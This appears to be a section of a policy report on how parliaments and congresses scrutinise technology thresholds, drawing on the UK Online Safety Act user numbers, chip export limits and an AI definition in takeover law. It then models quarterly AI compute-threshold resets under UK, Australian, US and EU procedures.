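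An outsider can usually tell whether an agency has applied the legislature's decision or made a new one by asking for lists of the developers bound before and after the change, with the reason each was added or removed. The agency has applied the legislature's decision if a developer is added because its latest model can now do what the law was written to catch. It has made a new decision if a developer is added because the agency now worries about a weaker model, or removed because the developer complained about the cost.

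## Technology thresholds that have already been through a legislature

British and American lawmakers have already dealt with numbers and definitions much like an AI threshold. British ministers have set the user numbers at which websites face the heaviest online safety duties, and have defined artificial intelligence to check company takeovers. Both countries limit exports of chips above a certain computing performance. Legislators debated some of these rules at length but changed none of the numbers.

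### User numbers in the Online Safety Act

The *Online Safety Act 2023* puts the most duties on "category 1" services, where posts spread most easily, quickly and widely. These services must, for example, let adults filter out users who have not verified their identity. Parliament left the Secretary of State to set the qualifying numbers by regulations, but required Ofcom to do research and give advice first. Both Houses must approve the first regulations, but later ones follow the negative procedure.

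Much of what outsiders know about how ministers chose the numbers comes from a High Court judgment, Johnson (2025), in *Wikimedia Foundation v Secretary of State for Science, Innovation and Technology*. Ofcom sent its advice on 29 February 2024. It recommended two ways for a service to fall into category 1:

- more than 34 million UK users, and a system that recommends content to them
- more than 7 million UK users, a recommendation system, and a way for users to forward or share each other's posts.

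The figures are roughly half and a tenth of the UK population. Ofcom had research showing that recommending and sharing content helps it spread, but it described its choice of numbers as a "regulatory judgement". It expected 12 to 16 services to qualify and thought this struck the right balance.

The Conservative Secretary of State worried that the criteria would catch Amazon but miss Pornhub and small, risky sites. After the July 2024 election, the Labour minister Baroness Jones was concerned about "outliers" such as Google Maps and eBay. Officials looked for narrower definitions but warned that these could create loopholes. Ofcom had little information on how recommendation systems differ between services, and it said it had no power to do further research until the first regulations were in force. Baroness Jones agreed "reluctantly", writing that "our hands are largely tied by the constraints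 of the Act". An AI law could put a minister in the same position if it let the regulator research a better threshold only after the first one had taken effect.

Ministers laid the draft on 16 December 2024, 291 days after Ofcom's advice, and Parliament finished dealing with it 70 days later. UK Parliament's log of the instrument shows that both scrutiny committees considered it in mid-January. The Lords committee published a short description, and the Joint Committee on Statutory Instruments did not report the instrument.

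### What MPs and peers did with the numbers

On 4 February 2025 a Commons committee debated the draft for 85 minutes (Hansard, 2025), about four times the median length of such debates in the 2019–21 session.

The main dispute was over a one-word change to the Act. In 2023 Baroness Morgan had persuaded Parliament to replace "and" with "or", so that regulations could put a service in category 1 because of its features, whatever its size. She and her supporters wanted to reach small sites such as suicide forums. The regulations did not use this option. The minister, Feryal Clark, told MPs that the Secretary of State "does not have the power to include them", because the Act required him to consider how easily, quickly and widely content spreads.

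Sir Jeremy Wright, a former Attorney General, replied that the Act required the Secretary of State to consider this factor, but not only this factor. His reading fits the text better, since the change to "or" would otherwise have had little purpose. Clark accepted that the Secretary of State could depart from Ofcom's advice if he published his reasons. She offered to send a letter from government lawyers, but the Scottish National Party MP Kirsty Blackman pointed out that it would arrive after the regulations had passed.

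MPs asked little about the figures. Blackman wondered whether ministers had chosen 34 million because Reddit had about 35 million British users. Robin Swann, an Ulster Unionist, noted that the count was a six-month average, so a site could remove some of its users to stay below the limit. Clark replied only that Ofcom had recommended the figures. An AI developer could similarly stay below a compute threshold by stopping a training run just short of it.

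Wright and Blackman had both worked on the original bill, but neither was on the committee, so they could speak but not vote. The committee backed the government by 10 votes, all from Labour MPs, to 3. The Conservatives did not oppose the regulations. The next day the government put the approval motion to the whole House without debate, and on 12 February MPs passed it by 320 votes to 178, according to UK Parliament's record of the vote (2025).

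Peers went further on 24 February. Hansard's record of the Lords debate (2025) shows that Lord Clement-Jones proposed adding words to the approval motion that regretted the treatment of small, high-risk sites and called on ministers to withdraw the regulations. Peers agreed by 86 votes to 55, with three Labour members voting against their own government. But such words have no legal force, and the Lords approved the regulations that evening. The Secretary of State signed them two days later, and they took effect on 27 February. The figures of 34 million and 7 million were the same in Ofcom's advice, the draft and the law.

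Baroness Jones gave peers a different explanation from the one given to MPs. She acknowledged that the regulations could have left out user numbers, but said that ministers had found no workable way to do this without catching hundreds of small, low-risk sites. Members could have tested this policy judgement if ministers had published the alternatives they had rejected. Lord Pannick, a barrister, believed that the department's drafters could solve the problem. Baroness Jones also cited the Joint Committee's consideration of the regulations when she defended them as legally valid, but that committee has no say on whether a threshold is sensible.

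Parliament had missed an earlier opportunity to influence the numbers, before the draft was laid, when ministers could still have changed them. While the bill was going through, the previous government had promised to share draft regulations with select committees before laying them, where possible. Lord Stevenson, a Labour peer, said the committees had instead received three days' notice.

### The Wikipedia case

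The Wikimedia Foundation, the American charity that hosts Wikipedia, took the government to court over the regulations. About 26 million people in the UK use Wikipedia each month. Software sorts new articles into a list for volunteer editors to check, and this might count as a system that recommends content. The foundation objected that letting readers filter out unverified users would not work when many people, some of them anonymous, had written the same article. It said it might have to turn away about three-quarters of its British readers or remove important features to stay out of category 1.

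When peers asked Baroness Jones whether the regulations would cover Wikipedia, she said that was for Ofcom to decide. The judgment showed that officials had told the Secretary of State in July 2024 that Wikipedia might be covered. They had also discussed ways to leave it out, such as exempting charities or services without paid advertising. The court therefore learned much more about the alternatives than Parliament had, but only because of a lawsuit heard five months after the regulations took effect.

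Mr Justice Johnson dismissed the claim on 11 August 2025. He accepted that the criteria were imperfect and might catch services where content did not spread quickly, but nobody had proposed a fully worked-out alternative. Parliament could have let Ofcom choose services one by one, since fewer than 20 were likely to qualify, but it had required general criteria and ministers had to follow that choice. Courts may take a similar view of a compute threshold, since any single number will catch some harmless models and miss some dangerous ones.

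Johnson also refused to hear the human rights arguments, largely because Wikimedia had not argued that the regulations definitely covered Wikipedia. But he warned that his ruling was not a "green light" for a system that would significantly impede Wikipedia. If Ofcom put Wikipedia in category 1 and the duties proved unworkable, the Secretary of State might have to amend the regulations or exempt similar services.

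Both Houses would have to approve an exemption for low-risk services such as Wikipedia. But if the Secretary of State instead raised the lower limit from 7 million to 30 million, the regulations would follow the negative procedure. That change would receive less parliamentary scrutiny even though it would release Wikipedia and every other service between those figures. A drafter could avoid this by requiring Parliament to approve any sufficiently large change to an AI threshold, whether or not it was the first.

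The thresholds did well on three of the four tests of scrutiny. Parliament received the draft ten weeks before it took effect. Members who had helped to write the Act examined it closely, and they did so in time, since the detailed codes for category 1 services would not be in force before 2027. The thresholds failed the fourth test, whether an objection could change the rule. Ofcom and the government chose the figures throughout, and even a majority in the Lords did not alter them. The court did not change them either, although its warning gives ministers a reason to do so later.

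A later threshold under the same Act, for deciding which companies must pay fees towards Ofcom's costs, was subject to weaker control. UK Parliament's record of the fees threshold regulations (2025) shows that ministers used the negative procedure for it in November 2025. That September, MPs had considered separate regulations on how to measure qualifying revenue. Hansard's *Draft Online Safety Act 2023 (Qualifying Worldwide Revenue) Regulations 2025* (2025) records that the chair opened by telling them that the regulations were narrow and that this was not the place for a wider debate on the Act.

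### Computing limits on chip exports

The American rules on chip exports have changed more often than the Online Safety Act numbers, and with less involvement from legislators. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security sets the limits. It has made several major changes since October 2022, using the same performance score as the British chip rule.

| Date | Change | What drove it |
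|---|---|---|
| October 2022 | Exporters need a licence to send China chips that score 4,800 or more and exchange data at 600 gigabytes per second or more | Concern about Chinese military use of AI |
| October 2023 | The department drops the data-exchange test and adds a limit based on the score relative to the chip's area | Chip makers had designed products to pass the old test |
| January 2025 | The AI Diffusion Rule extends licensing to most of the world and covers some AI models | Concern about chips reaching China through other countries, and about where the most advanced AI would be built |
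| May 2025 | The department announces that it will withdraw the Diffusion Rule | A new administration, after complaints from companies and foreign governments |
| January 2026 | The department agrees to consider some sales to China case by case, for chips that score below 21,000 | President Trump's decision to allow sales of a more powerful Nvidia chip |

The 2023 revision is the clearest example of companies responding to a threshold. After the first rule, Nvidia made versions of its chips for China that calculated as fast as before but exchanged data at about 400 gigabytes per second. The rule covered only chips that met both its calculation and data-exchange thresholds, so these were legal to sell. The department took a year to close the gap. Nvidia then designed another chip, the H20, to fit under the new limits.

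In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia by letter that it needed a licence to sell the H20 chip to China, and a few months later the government changed its mind. Neither decision changed the published thresholds, so members of Congress who watched only the thresholds would have missed both. European legislators who did the same could miss the Commission's decisions on individual AI models.

The AI Diffusion Rule is the closest precedent because it included an AI threshold. It would have required licences to export the weights (the numbers a model learns in training) of the most advanced closed models if they had been trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It also sorted countries into three groups and limited how much computing power most of them could buy. The Biden administration published it on 15 January 2025, five days before leaving office, and gave companies until 15 May to comply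 with most of it.

American export law exempts these rules from the usual requirement to publish a proposal and invite comments first, so the department could issue the Diffusion Rule in final form and take comments afterwards. Nvidia attacked it publicly, and the European Commission objected that it divided the EU, since only some member states were in the favoured group. In April a group of Republican senators wrote to the Commerce Secretary asking him to withdraw it. On 13 May, two days before companies had to comply, the department announced that it would withdraw the rule and told its staff not to enforce it.

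Congress could have tried to cancel the rule under the Congressional Review Act, and conditions were as favourable as they ever are, just after a change of president. But no resolution against a chip export rule has become law, and the senators got what they wanted with a letter. Because the department withdrew the rule itself, it can still issue a similar one. If Congress had cancelled the rule, the Act's ban on any "substantially the same" rule might have stopped the department from setting another threshold for exports of model weights.

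The senators' letter may have helped, but the administration was already hostile to its predecessor's policy and had heard the same complaints from companies. In January 2026 the House Foreign Affairs Committee approved a bill that would give Congress a more direct role, letting it review and block individual sales of advanced chips to China, much as it can with major arms sales. The Congressional Review Act does not normally cover decisions on individual sales.

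The Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee did not comment on the British chip limit of April 2024, but someone who followed American policy could have asked why it included a data-exchange test. The Americans had dropped theirs the previous autumn because companies had designed chips to avoid it. Nvidia's H800 scored more than 15,000, far above the British limit, but it exchanged data too slowly to be covered.

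The department may have had good reasons for its wording, such as agreement with other countries, and other export controls may have covered such chips. But the Lords committee published no question about the wording. It could have compared the entry with the American one and asked the department to explain the difference, without judging whether 6,000 was the right score. The department has since revised the entry itself.

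The British rules passed the first test, since Parliament received them promptly. They did worse on the second, because the people who understood the numbers worked for the department and the chip companies. Parliament held no debate or vote, so the other two tests hardly applied. In the United States, the executive made every important revision, in response to company engineering, foreign policy or a change of president. No court set aside any of these thresholds.

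### A definition of artificial intelligence

The third case, the National Security and Investment Act 2021, has no numerical technology threshold. It lets the British government block or attach conditions to takeovers that threaten national security. Anyone buying more than 25% of a company in one of 17 sensitive sectors must first notify the government, or the deal is legally void. Ministers define the sectors, including artificial intelligence, in regulations.

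The regulations define AI as technology that enables a device or software to perceive its environment through data, interpret that data in a way designed to approximate human cognitive abilities, and make recommendations, predictions or decisions towards an objective. Because that definition describes a very large number of products, the regulations cover a company only if it develops AI for advanced robotics, for cyber security, or for identifying or tracking people, objects or events.

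This limit came from a consultation. In November 2020, while the bill was still before Parliament, the government published draft definitions for all 17 sectors. Businesses and lawyers complained that the wording on AI would force a huge range of ordinary deals into the system, and in March 2021 ministers narrowed it to the three purposes. Both Houses approved the regulations later that year, after ministers had already made the most important change. The regulations took effect on 4 January 2022.

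The definition was broad enough to cover the chatbots that became popular a year later, so ministers did not have to rewrite it, as they might have had to with a numerical threshold. But companies have had to work out whether a general-purpose model is for one of the three purposes, and more of them face that question as AI spreads into ordinary software. The legal test can therefore cover more deals each year without an amendment for Parliament to vote on.

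Ministers asked businesses in November 2023 how the system was working. In July 2025, three and a half years after the definition took effect, they consulted on revised descriptions of the sectors, including AI. They were responding to companies' experience, and no vote in Parliament had forced them to review the rules. Any new definition still needs the approval of both Houses.

Parliament received the 2021 regulations in draft and voted before they took effect. The consultation did more to meet the other two tests, because it reached people who would have to apply the definition and came when ministers could still rewrite it. But most of those people were companies and their advisers, who wanted to report fewer deals. A parliamentary committee taking evidence during the consultation could also have asked security specialists which deals the narrower wording would miss.

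## A quarterly AI threshold put through each procedure

None of these thresholds changed on a fixed timetable. Suppose instead that a minister or agency reset a compute threshold four times in 2026, on Mondays 13 weeks apart. The threshold starts the year at 10²⁵ FLOP. Each reset lowers it by about a fifth, to keep up with an ability whose training compute halves every nine months. The new figures are 8 × 10²⁴ on 12 January, 6.3 × 10²⁴ on 13 April, 5 × 10²⁴ on 13 July and 4 × 10²⁴ on 12 October. A fifth reset follows on 11 January 2027. Authorities in the UK, Australia, the United States and the EU issue the same figures on the same days.

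### Turning the deadlines into dates

The 40-day period for annulling a British instrument pauses whenever both Houses are away for more than four days. According to UK Parliament's *Recess dates and non-sitting periods*, both were away from 24 July to 31 August and from 18 September to 11 October. Objectors to the July figure therefore had 11 days in July, 17 in September and 12 in October. The period ended on 23 October and spanned 103 calendar days.

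The objection period for the April figure is interrupted by the end of the parliamentary session. Parallel Parliament's *Wednesday 29th April 2026* (2026) records that Parliament closed that day until 13 May, and a recess followed from 22 to 31 May. The period therefore includes 17 days in April, nine in May and 14 in June, ending on 14 June. The same method gives the correct end date for a real instrument, UK Parliament's *Statutory Auditors and Third Country Auditors (Amendment) Regulations 2026* (2026), which was laid on 21 April with an objection period ending on 22 June (9 + 9 + 22 days).

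The other two British periods are simpler. The January period has 32 days before the February recess and eight after it, ending on 2 March. The October period runs without a break to 20 November, because the Lords' long weekend that month was too short to pause the count.

Approval of a British draft takes four to six weeks. The timetable below assumes six and leaves out the same recesses. The last steps can be quick. *Valerie Chairs Second Delegated Legislation Committee* (Vaz, 2026) describes a committee of MPs that debated draft energy regulations on 14 April, ten days before they were due to take effect.

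In Australia, senators have 15 sitting days after an instrument is tabled to give notice of a disallowance motion. Suppose the agency registered the January figure on 12 January and tabled it on 5 February. The Senate then sat for four days from 2 March, three from 10 March, four from 23 March and three from 30 March. The 15th sitting day was 12 May, 96 days after tabling, which matches the deadline that Parliament of Australia published for instruments tabled on 5 February.

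The agency could not table the April figure until 12 May, when the Senate next met. The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Draft Legislation Program for the Senate* (2026) scheduled two more sitting days that week, eight in late June and early July, and five in August up to the 18th. This time, 15 sitting days took 98 calendar days, partly because the House of Representatives sits in some weeks when senators are instead questioning officials about spending, and those weeks do not count in the Senate.

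If a senator gives notice on the last day, the Senate has another 15 sitting days to deal with the motion. For the January figure, that second period also ended on 18 August, 218 days after registration. Later dates are estimates. The Point's *Parliament sits for less than half the year* (2025) counted 15 weeks of Senate sittings in the proposed calendar for 2026, 11 of which were over by 10 September.

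The American deadline for a fast-track vote is 60 Senate session days, including brief meetings at which nobody votes. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Calendars for March 26, 2026* (2026) shows 51 such days in the first 83 calendar days of the session, and 202 in 2025. At these rates, 60 session days take 98 calendar days (60 × 83 ÷ 51) and 108 calendar days respectively. Members must introduce a resolution sooner, within 60 calendar days of receiving the rule.

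The October figure would fall in the lookback period, so the next Congress could review it afresh. The table below assumes that the 2027 deadlines follow the pattern the Congressional Research Service estimated for 2026.

The EU's three months for objecting, and the possible three-month extension, are calendar months, so no conversion is necessary.

### The timetable

In this table a reset "arrives" on the day the authority issues it. The American dates assume that each reset counts as a major rule, which must wait 60 days. The Australian dates are for the Senate.

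| Procedure | Reset | Takes effect | Objection must start by | Cancellation possible until | Does the next reset arrive first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UK negative | 12 January | 2 February | 2 March | 2 March | No |
| UK negative | 13 April | 4 May | 14 June | 14 June | No |
| UK negative | 13 July | 3 August | 23 October | 23 October | Yes |
| UK negative | 12 October | 2 November | 20 November | 20 November | No |
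| UK draft affirmative | 12 January | Early March | The vote | The vote | No |
| UK draft affirmative | 13 April | Mid-June | The vote | The vote | No |
| UK draft affirmative | 13 July | Late October | The vote | The vote | Yes |
| UK draft affirmative | 12 October | Late November | The vote | The vote | No |
| Australian disallowance | 12 January | 13 January | 12 May | 18 August | Yes |
| Australian disallowance | 13 April | 14 April | 18 August | October or November | Yes |
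| Australian disallowance | 13 July | 14 July | October or November | Early 2027 | Yes |
| Australian disallowance | 12 October | 13 October | Early 2027 | Mid-2027 | Yes |
| US Congressional Review Act | 12 January | 13 March | About 12 March | Late April | Yes |
| US Congressional Review Act | 13 April | 12 June | About 11 June | Late July | Yes |
| US Congressional Review Act | 13 July | 11 September | About 10 September | Late October | Yes |
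| US Congressional Review Act | 12 October | 11 December | Late March 2027 | Late May 2027 | Yes |
| EU objection | 12 January | After 12 April | 12 April | 12 April, or 12 July if extended | Only if extended |
| EU objection | 13 April | After 13 July | 13 July | 13 July, or 13 October if extended | Same day, or yes if extended |
| EU objection | 13 July | After 13 October | 13 October | 13 October, or 13 January 2027 if extended | Yes, by a day |
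| EU objection | 12 October | After 12 January 2027 | 12 January 2027 | 12 January 2027, or 12 April 2027 if extended | Yes, by a day |

The British negative procedure would work less well in practice than it appears to here. The April figure takes effect while Parliament is closed between sessions, and the July figure during the summer recess. MPs could annul either figure only after companies had started to comply.

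In Australia, even if no senator objects, the next figure arrives before the deadline for objecting to the current one. By mid-August 2026, a company could not be sure that the April or July figures would stand, and a notice against the January figure might still be waiting for a vote. American companies have more certainty if nobody introduces a resolution within 60 days, because Congress can then no longer use the fast procedure. The exception is an autumn reset. Roll Call's *Senate releases its 2026 calendar* (2025) shows both chambers away for nearly all of October before the midterm elections, so the October figure would have arrived while Congress was not voting and been left to the next Congress.

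### Cancelling a number that has already been replaced

A developer whose model took 5.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train would have no duties under the January and April thresholds, but would have them under the July threshold of 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP and the October threshold.

Suppose first that MPs annul the July figure on 22 October. The October figure has already arrived but does not take effect until 2 November. Section 5 of the Statutory Instruments Act 1946 bars further proceedings under the July instrument after the vote and allows the King to revoke it. Anything done under it beforehand remains valid. If the regulator fined the developer in September for failing to report, the fine would stand, and the developer could not recover what it had spent on tests.

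It is less clear which number would apply next. Under the Interpretation Act 1978, revoking an instrument does not normally bring back what it replaced, so the developer's lawyers could argue that the April figure of 6.3 × 10²⁴ had not returned and there was no threshold for 11 days. On 2 November the October figure of 4 × 10²⁴ would take effect, because MPs had not voted on it. Members who thought 5 × 10²⁴ was too strict would then have an even stricter threshold. To prevent that, they would have to annul both instruments.

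If the October instrument only replaces "5 × 10²⁴" with "4 × 10²⁴", it may have nothing to amend once MPs have annulled the July instrument. A drafter can avoid this by writing out the whole definition in each instrument.

None of this arises under the draft affirmative procedure, because if either House refuses the July draft, the April figure continues and the developer never has any duties under the July one. The vote in the chamber decides the outcome. UK Parliament's *Draft affirmative Motion to consider the instrument tabled* explains that a draft can go ahead even if the committee of MPs debating it votes against the motion, because that motion only records that they have considered it.

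In Australia, the Senate can vote on a number that two later instruments have replaced. Suppose it disallows the January figure on 18 August. Disallowance applies only from that day, when the July figure is already in force, so the developer with the 5.5 × 10²⁴ model would probably still have its duties. But disallowance normally revives the earlier rule, which here set the threshold at 10²⁵. If the later instruments only amended the January one, the developer could argue that they had lapsed with it and that the threshold was 10²⁵ again. If each instrument set the figure independently, that argument would be much weaker. Senators who wanted 10²⁵ back would be safer giving notice of motions to disallow the April and July figures too, which they could still do on 18 August.

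A disallowance notice can delay the agency before any vote. Australia's *Legislative Instruments Act 2003*, as the Act was originally named (Federal Register of Legislation, 2003), bars an agency from making an instrument that is the same in substance as one still subject to disallowance. On the Federal Court's narrow reading of "same in substance", the agency could issue the July figure while a notice against the January one was pending. On the High Court's broader reading, it might have to wait, because a slightly lower threshold has much the same effect. A single notice in May could then hold up resets until August.

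The US Congressional Review Act treats a cancelled rule as though it had never taken effect. If Congress cancelled the July figure in late October, the April figure would apply, with legal effect from 11 September. The regulator would lose the basis for any penalty it had imposed on the developer under the July figure.

That rule could hurt a developer if the agency had been raising the threshold instead of lowering it. If a new rule exempted the developer's model, the developer skipped its tests, and Congress then cancelled the rule, the developer would legally have had duties all along. A court would probably be reluctant to punish a company for following a rule that was in force at the time, but the company would have to start testing immediately.

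The October figure would already be due to take effect. The Act's ban on "substantially the same" rules covers only those issued after a cancellation, and the agency had issued this one before it. The January 2027 reset would come after the cancellation, so the agency might be able to keep 4 × 10²⁴ but not replace it with 3.2 × 10²⁴. No court has decided a case like this.

In the EU, a cancelled figure would never have bound anyone, although some developers may have spent money preparing for it. But an extension could put the figures in the wrong order. If the Parliament took six months over the July figure and three over the October one, the October figure would clear on 12 January 2027 and the July figure a day later. Unless the Commission had drafted the rules to prevent this, the older figure might replace the newer one.

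### Yearly and monthly resets

If the threshold were reset once a year, every procedure would finish before the next reset. The slowest example is a rule sent to Congress at the start of a lookback period, which can stay open to a fast-track vote for about nine months. An Australian figure can stay in doubt for about seven months, and an EU figure for six.

At the other extreme, suppose the authority issues a new figure every four weeks. In the UK, the July figure would take effect on 3 August and the next one would replace it on 31 August, the day before MPs returned. The Commons would have sat for four days between receiving the July figure and 31 August. If the August instrument revoked the July one, Parliament's procedure on the July one would also end, as Procedure Browser's *Objection period ends* explains. Outside the recesses, a figure would remain in force for only about nine days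 after its 40 days ended.

In Britain, if the July draft took six weeks of parliamentary time, three newer drafts would have arrived by the time the Houses voted on it in late October, and the Houses would have little reason to approve any but the latest. In Australia, three or four newer figures would arrive before the deadline for objecting to each one.

| Procedure | From reset to last possible cancellation | Pace at which it stops working |
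|---|---|---|
| UK negative | 40 to 103 days | Faster than every three and a half months over the summer, or every six weeks at other times |
| UK draft affirmative | Four to six weeks, or up to 15 weeks over the summer | About the same |
| Australian disallowance | About four months, or seven if a senator objects on the last day | Faster than every four to seven months |
| US Congressional Review Act | 14 to 16 weeks, or up to nine months with the lookback | Faster than every four months, or every nine with the lookback |
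| EU objection | Three months, or six if extended | Faster than every three to six months |

"Stops working" here means that a new figure arrives while legislators can still cancel the old one. Updating the threshold every three months is therefore too fast for Australia and the United States and leaves the EU no margin.

The EU's wait also makes each figure less accurate. A figure that is right when the Commission proposes it in January is about a quarter too high when it takes effect in April, and about 60% too high when the next one replaces it in July. Resetting the figure every four weeks would still leave it up to about 35% too high, because each figure would already be three months old when it took effect. The Commission could reduce the error by proposing the figure it expects to need three months later, but it would then have to defend a forecast.

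### The period, the hours and the expertise

The objection period, a lack of time for debate, and an inability to judge the number can each stop legislators from checking a threshold. A faster pace affects each differently.

Debating the resets would take little time. At the median debate lengths for British affirmative instruments, 66 minutes across the two Houses, four resets would take about four and a half hours a year and 13 would take about 14. At 30 minutes for each motion, the limit that the Australian Senate set in March 2026, four disallowance debates would take two hours. American resolutions could take longer, because the Congressional Review Act allows up to ten hours of Senate debate on each. If senators contested every reset, four would take at most 40 hours and 13 at most 130.

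But under the UK negative procedure, a shortage of debating time would limit scrutiny first, however often the threshold changed. At the 2019–21 rate of one Commons debate for every 113 negative instruments, MPs would debate a quarterly threshold reset about once every 28 years. An AI threshold might attract more interest than the average instrument, but ministers would still decide whether MPs had time to debate it, even if the 40-day objection period were longer.

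The draft affirmative procedure guarantees time for scrutiny, so a lack of expertise is the first limit, especially as each draft goes to a new committee of MPs. The objection period becomes the tighter limit only if the minister lays drafts every few weeks or just before the summer.

A permanent committee could reuse what it learned about the subject, so more frequent resets would add less to the work of judging the threshold than it might seem. If a specialist needed 40 hours to check the evidence behind each figure, four resets a year would take 160 hours and 13 would take 520, less than a third of a full-time post. None of the committees in these systems has such a specialist post, so even if the threshold were reset only once a year, expertise would be the first limit in Australia and the EU too.

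If the threshold changed every quarter, the first limit in Australia would be the length of the objection period. Senators would have time to read the figure, take advice and object, but the next figure would arrive before the current one was settled. Debating time would not be the obstacle, because a motion that isn't voted on succeeds automatically.

Quarterly updates would also take the EU to the limit of its objection period, and it would reach that limit sooner if the Parliament asked for more time. Members who receive a figure in mid-July lose most of the first six weeks to the summer break, and they need to find 361 votes to object in the time left.

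In the United States, the objection period is also the first of the three limits that a quarterly threshold would meet, but the president's veto usually matters before any of them. If the White House changed hands, the new Congress could use the fast procedure against only the one or two figures issued since about the previous August, plus any older ones the agency had failed to report.

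## Choosing the scrutiny for a power that will be used often

The choices a drafter makes when writing the bill that creates a power partly determine how long legislators have to object to each rule, how much time they have to debate it and what expertise they can draw on. The earliest choices, about the scope of the power, matter most because a narrow power needs less checking each time a minister uses it.

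### What stays in the Act

An Act can let a minister change a number only within a fixed range. Legislators then debate the range once, in a bill they can amend, and a bad choice within it can do only limited harm.

Limits on the power have to cover both increases and cuts. New Zealand ministers can change tobacco duty by order. The Act stops them from raising it faster than consumer prices but does not limit cuts. In November 2024 they used the power to halve the duty on heated tobacco products, arguing that lower prices would encourage smokers to switch from cigarettes. The New Zealand Parliament's debate on the *Secondary Legislation Confirmation Bill (No 3)* (2025) records that the customs service could not give MPs an earlier example of such a cut. An AI Act could leave the same gap if it protected developers from sudden cuts to a compute threshold but did not limit increases, because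 a minister could then raise the threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁸ FLOP and release every developer from its duties.

Limits don't work if they are so wide that no minister ever reaches them, or so narrow that the right figure soon lies outside them. If the threshold stays at its lower limit for several resets in a row, that limit is probably out of date.

An Act can also contain a formula that changes the number automatically. This saves work, but any error in the formula grows over time. Suppose the Act assumed that the computation needed for a given ability halves every eight months, the central estimate in the 2024 study of algorithmic progress. After two years, a threshold of 10²⁵ would have fallen to 1.25 × 10²⁴. If the true halving time were five months, the right figure would be about 3.6 × 10²³, and the threshold would be 3.5 times too high. If it were 14 months, the threshold would be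 2.4 times too low. No one has to sign a new rule or lay it before the legislature when a formula changes the number, so nothing would prompt legislators to notice the error. The Act would need to require the regulator to publish a yearly comparison of the formula's figure with the figure supported by the regulator's own tests.

Ministers often present a choice between a broad power and an Act that contains every detail, which the Delegated Powers and Regulatory Reform Committee called a "false dichotomy" when it examined a bill on medicines. The Hansard Society's *Framework legislation and Henry VIII powers* (2025) accepts that fast-moving fields such as AI may occasionally justify a bill made up mostly of powers. It suggests that the Act should contain a first set of rules, with a power to update them, and that ministers should publish draft regulations alongside the bill. On a 2018 bill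 about charging points for electric vehicles, the committee similarly accepted that ministers could not yet know what rules the technology would need, but wanted the bill to define more tightly who would have to obey them. A drafter could do the same for AI by specifying in the Act which kinds of company ministers may regulate, even if the numerical threshold has to change.

### What the minister must do first

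To avoid the problem Ofcom had with its user thresholds, an AI Act should give the regulator its research powers before anyone has to choose a number. It should also require the regulator to publish its advice, so that legislators can see where the minister departs from it.

Such requirements need a penalty. In February 2019 two Lords sub-committees complained to the Chancellor that departments were producing impact assessments well after laying instruments, and sometimes after Parliament had debated them. He agreed that timely assessments were important, according to a House of Lords summary of committee work. But the problem continued, and Local Government Lawyer reported that an improvement the committee had noticed in 2017 was lost when Brexit and the pandemic increased the volume of instruments. The Hansard Society's *Proposals for a New System for Delegated Legislation* (2023) would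 let a committee delay approval of an instrument until ministers supplied the missing documents. For an AI threshold, the old figure would stay in force in the meantime, giving the department a reason to be on time. Departments can still meet such a requirement with stock text, though this would be obvious if the reasons for the October figure repeated those for July.

The "super-affirmative" procedure adds an advance draft. For legislative reform orders, which British ministers use to remove regulatory burdens, this draft stays before Parliament for 60 days while committees take evidence, according to UK Parliament's *Super-affirmative pre-approval period ends*. The committees can recommend changes, which the minister must consider before laying a final draft, changed or not, for both Houses to approve.

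In 2018 this procedure stopped a rule without a vote in either chamber. A committee from each House examined a draft order on the levy that bookmakers pay to horse racing, and the two committees questioned the minister together. Both concluded that the draft did not meet the legal requirements for such an order. They had this influence because they reported while the text was still a draft.

One case cannot show how often this happens, and ministers rarely use the procedure. The Scottish Parliament's *Delegated Powers and Law Reform Committee* page records two super-affirmative drafts in 2025–26, compared with 270 ordinary instruments. The procedure is also too slow for a number that is updated every quarter. Sixty days plus the usual four to six weeks for approval is 88 to 102 days, and a quarter has about 91. It would suit the parts of an AI rule that change less often, such as the method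 for counting computation or the tests that support a capability definition. If ministers always laid the final draft unchanged, the consultation would probably have become a formality.

### Who decides how much scrutiny a change gets

The Act that grants the power usually fixes the scrutiny procedure in advance. This makes scrutiny predictable, but the drafter has to guess which future changes will matter. The Online Safety Act requires both Houses to approve the first thresholds but not later ones, however large the change.

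Parliament tried another method for Brexit. Under the EU (Withdrawal) Act 2018, a minister who wanted to use the negative procedure for certain changes to former EU law first had to lay a proposal before Parliament. A committee in each House then had ten sitting days to sift it, which meant recommending whether the instrument should go through the affirmative procedure instead. The minister could reject either committee's advice but had to explain why in writing.

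The UK Parliament's *Committee sifting period ends* lists 422 of these sifting periods, and its *Statutory instrument should be laid under the affirmative procedure* has 80 entries. The committees therefore moved roughly a fifth of the proposals to the stronger procedure. The true share is a little higher, because some instruments were sifted more than once.

The two committees often chose different instruments. UK Parliament's *European Statutory Instruments Committee (ESIC) recommended the instrument should follow the affirmative procedure* lists 57 recommendations from the Commons, and its Lords equivalent, *Secondary Legislation Scrutiny Committee (SLSC) recommended the instrument should follow the affirmative procedure*, lists 53, but only about 30 instruments appear on both. Each committee set its own criteria, and either committee alone would have missed many instruments that the other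 thought worth a debate.

Ministers do not seem to have rejected any of the recommendations, according to the House of Lords' *SLSC Sifting of proposed negatives* (2020), which the committee updated after Parliament extended sifting to a 2023 Act. This is a better record than critics expected. Blackwell's *EU (Withdrawal) Act SIs* (2018) had called the sift "toothless" because MPs removed a Lords amendment that would have made recommendations binding, as they are under some earlier Acts. But ministers may have had little reason to refuse, because an upgraded instrument went to the same kind of short Commons debate as any other affirmative instrument, and the government kept its majority. Blackwell also pointed out that a minister could avoid the sift by declaring an instrument urgent.

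In October 2018 the Lords committee set up two sub-committees and brought in 11 extra members to help with sifting. By the following April the sub-committees had met 49 times. They examined 201 proposals on top of 741 ordinary instruments. Resetting AI thresholds four times a year would add very little to that workload.

The Hansard Society wants to sift every instrument. Its 2023 proposals would replace the negative and affirmative procedures with a single one:

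- Ministers would lay nearly all instruments in draft.
- A joint committee of MPs and peers would let most of them through and pick out those that deserve more scrutiny.
- Permanent Commons committees would examine the instruments that the joint committee had picked, replacing the temporary ones.
- Any member could propose revoking an instrument within 30 sitting days of a minister signing it, unless the Commons had already approved it after a debate in the main chamber.

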